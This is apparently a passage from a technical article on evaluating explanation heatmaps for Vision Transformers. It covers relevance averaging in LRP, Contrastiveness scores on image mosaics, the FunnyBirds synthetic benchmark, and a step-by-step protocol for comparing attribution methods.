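The z-plus rule has a related weakness, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf analysed in 2020. Because it passes on only positive shares, each layer averages the relevance further. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the matching neuron below and 40% to the other. Two classes that start with relevances of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer, and about (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) after three. The map then hardly depends on the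 class or the upper weights. Residual connections slow this process by passing some relevance back unmixed, and Transformer Attribution reintroduces class information through its gradients.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In 2023, Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, showed that uninformative noisy maps score very well, since two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. They also showed that a neuron with a large activation tends to keep a large influence after the layers above it are scrambled. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure, and a method shouldn't score higher just because its map changes more. The test can rule out maps that ignore the upper layers, but it can't rank methods. The August 2026 benchmark doesn't include the test, so it doesn't compare the 13 methods on this point.

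### Explaining a second class

One control test keeps the network and the image fixed and changes only the class being explained. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" should differ, and each should mostly highlight evidence for its own class. Researchers can make many such images by joining four photographs into a mosaic, so they also know roughly where the evidence for each class lies.

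In the version that Vukadin and colleagues call Contrastiveness, one of the four photographs shows the class being explained. Relevance on that photograph counts as +1 and relevance on the others as −1, with a smaller penalty where the network considers the classes similar. The total, divided by all the relevance, is the score, and negative scores become 0. These are the results on ViT-Base:

| Method | ImageNet | PascalVOC |
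|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.821 | 0.679 |
| LayerCAM | 0.745 | 0.557 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.530 |
| absLRP | 0.564 | 0.476 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.475 | 0.394 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.164 | 0.169 |
| Rollout | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.000 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.475 means that on average at most 74% of the relevance fell on the right photograph, compared with 25% for an even map. For HiResCAM, the upper limit is 91%. Rollout and last-layer attention inevitably fail because they produce the same map for every class. Grad-CAM does well here even though it couldn't separate "dog" from "cat" in the three-token example. That example had a single head, whereas a real network has many, and Grad-CAM can weight their maps differently for each class.

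Results for the z-plus rule on the convolutional network VGG-16 support the averaging argument. The rule scored 0.003 for Contrastiveness, although it ranked among the better methods on Vukadin and colleagues' measure of local consistency. A variant of LRP that also sends back negative relevance from competing classes scored 0.407 for Contrastiveness.

A mosaic test can't show whether the relevance is in the right place within a photograph, because marking one pixel at the centre of the correct quadrant scores as well as marking the animal's face. A mosaic is also an unusual input for the network, and in a Vision Transformer information passes between the four photographs in every block. The test is best at exposing methods that ignore the class. Taking the class into account is a basic requirement, but two widely used methods don't meet it.

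### Birds with removable parts

Synthetic images can provide something close to ground truth for explanations. Hesse and colleagues rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, in 50,000 training images and 500 test images. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. When its remaining parts match several species, the training labels include all of them.

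To compare a heatmap with the network, the tester adds up the relevance on each part, then removes the parts one at a time and records how far the class score falls. The summed relevances should correlate with these falls. Removing single parts underrates redundant ones, as it does with patches, so a second check uses sets of parts that are enough to identify a species. The researchers know these sets because they chose how to combine the parts. If the wings and tail are enough, and so are the wings and beak, a map that marks the wings and feet covers half of either set and scores 0.5. A map that marks everything would score 1, so a further check penalises relevance on parts that don't matter.

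Other checks keep only the parts the map marks as important, or remove only those, and see whether the prediction stays the same. Whole parts are safer to use than single pixels, because a set of pixels can be enough for a confident prediction without being the basis for the original one. Chefer and colleagues found that a sparse set of pixels from an ordinary photograph could make a Vision Transformer more than 90% confident in a randomly chosen label, such as "shovel".

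FunnyBirds also measures whether the network itself uses the background. The tester removes each background object and counts it as unimportant if the class score falls by less than 5%. Localisation benchmarks on photographs usually skip this step, and without it we cannot tell whether a map that highlights the background is wrong.

The known answer still rests on the assumption that the network processes each part separately, because the tests correlate relevances with the effects of single parts. Hesse and colleagues say real networks need not work this way. Nishankar and colleagues say the tests cover isotropic Vision Transformers but not hierarchical ones, so they can't check the relevance rules for merged patches or linear attention.

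### A short protocol

Someone choosing a method for a particular Vision Transformer could run the tests in this order, on the same images and with the same checkpoint throughout:

1. Add three dummy maps to the comparison: random values, an even map and a bright spot in the centre. A score that doesn't separate them from the real methods is of no use on these images.
2. Scramble the final layer, then explain a second class in photographs or mosaics with two kinds of object. Drop any method whose map barely changes, but give no credit for changing more than another method.
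3. Remove patches in both orders, once by dropping tokens and once with a filler, and use the area between the curves. If the two versions disagree about which method is better, report both.
4. Compute energy scores on images whose objects are small or off-centre, and compare them with the share of the image that the object covers.
5. When a map marks the background, replace that background and measure the change in the class score before calling the map wrong.
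6. Test the surviving methods on images with known causes, such as FunnyBirds, after training the same architecture on them.
7. Use stability and running time only to choose between methods that remain. In the August 2026 benchmark, AttnLRP took about 57 milliseconds per map and Occlusion about 11 seconds.
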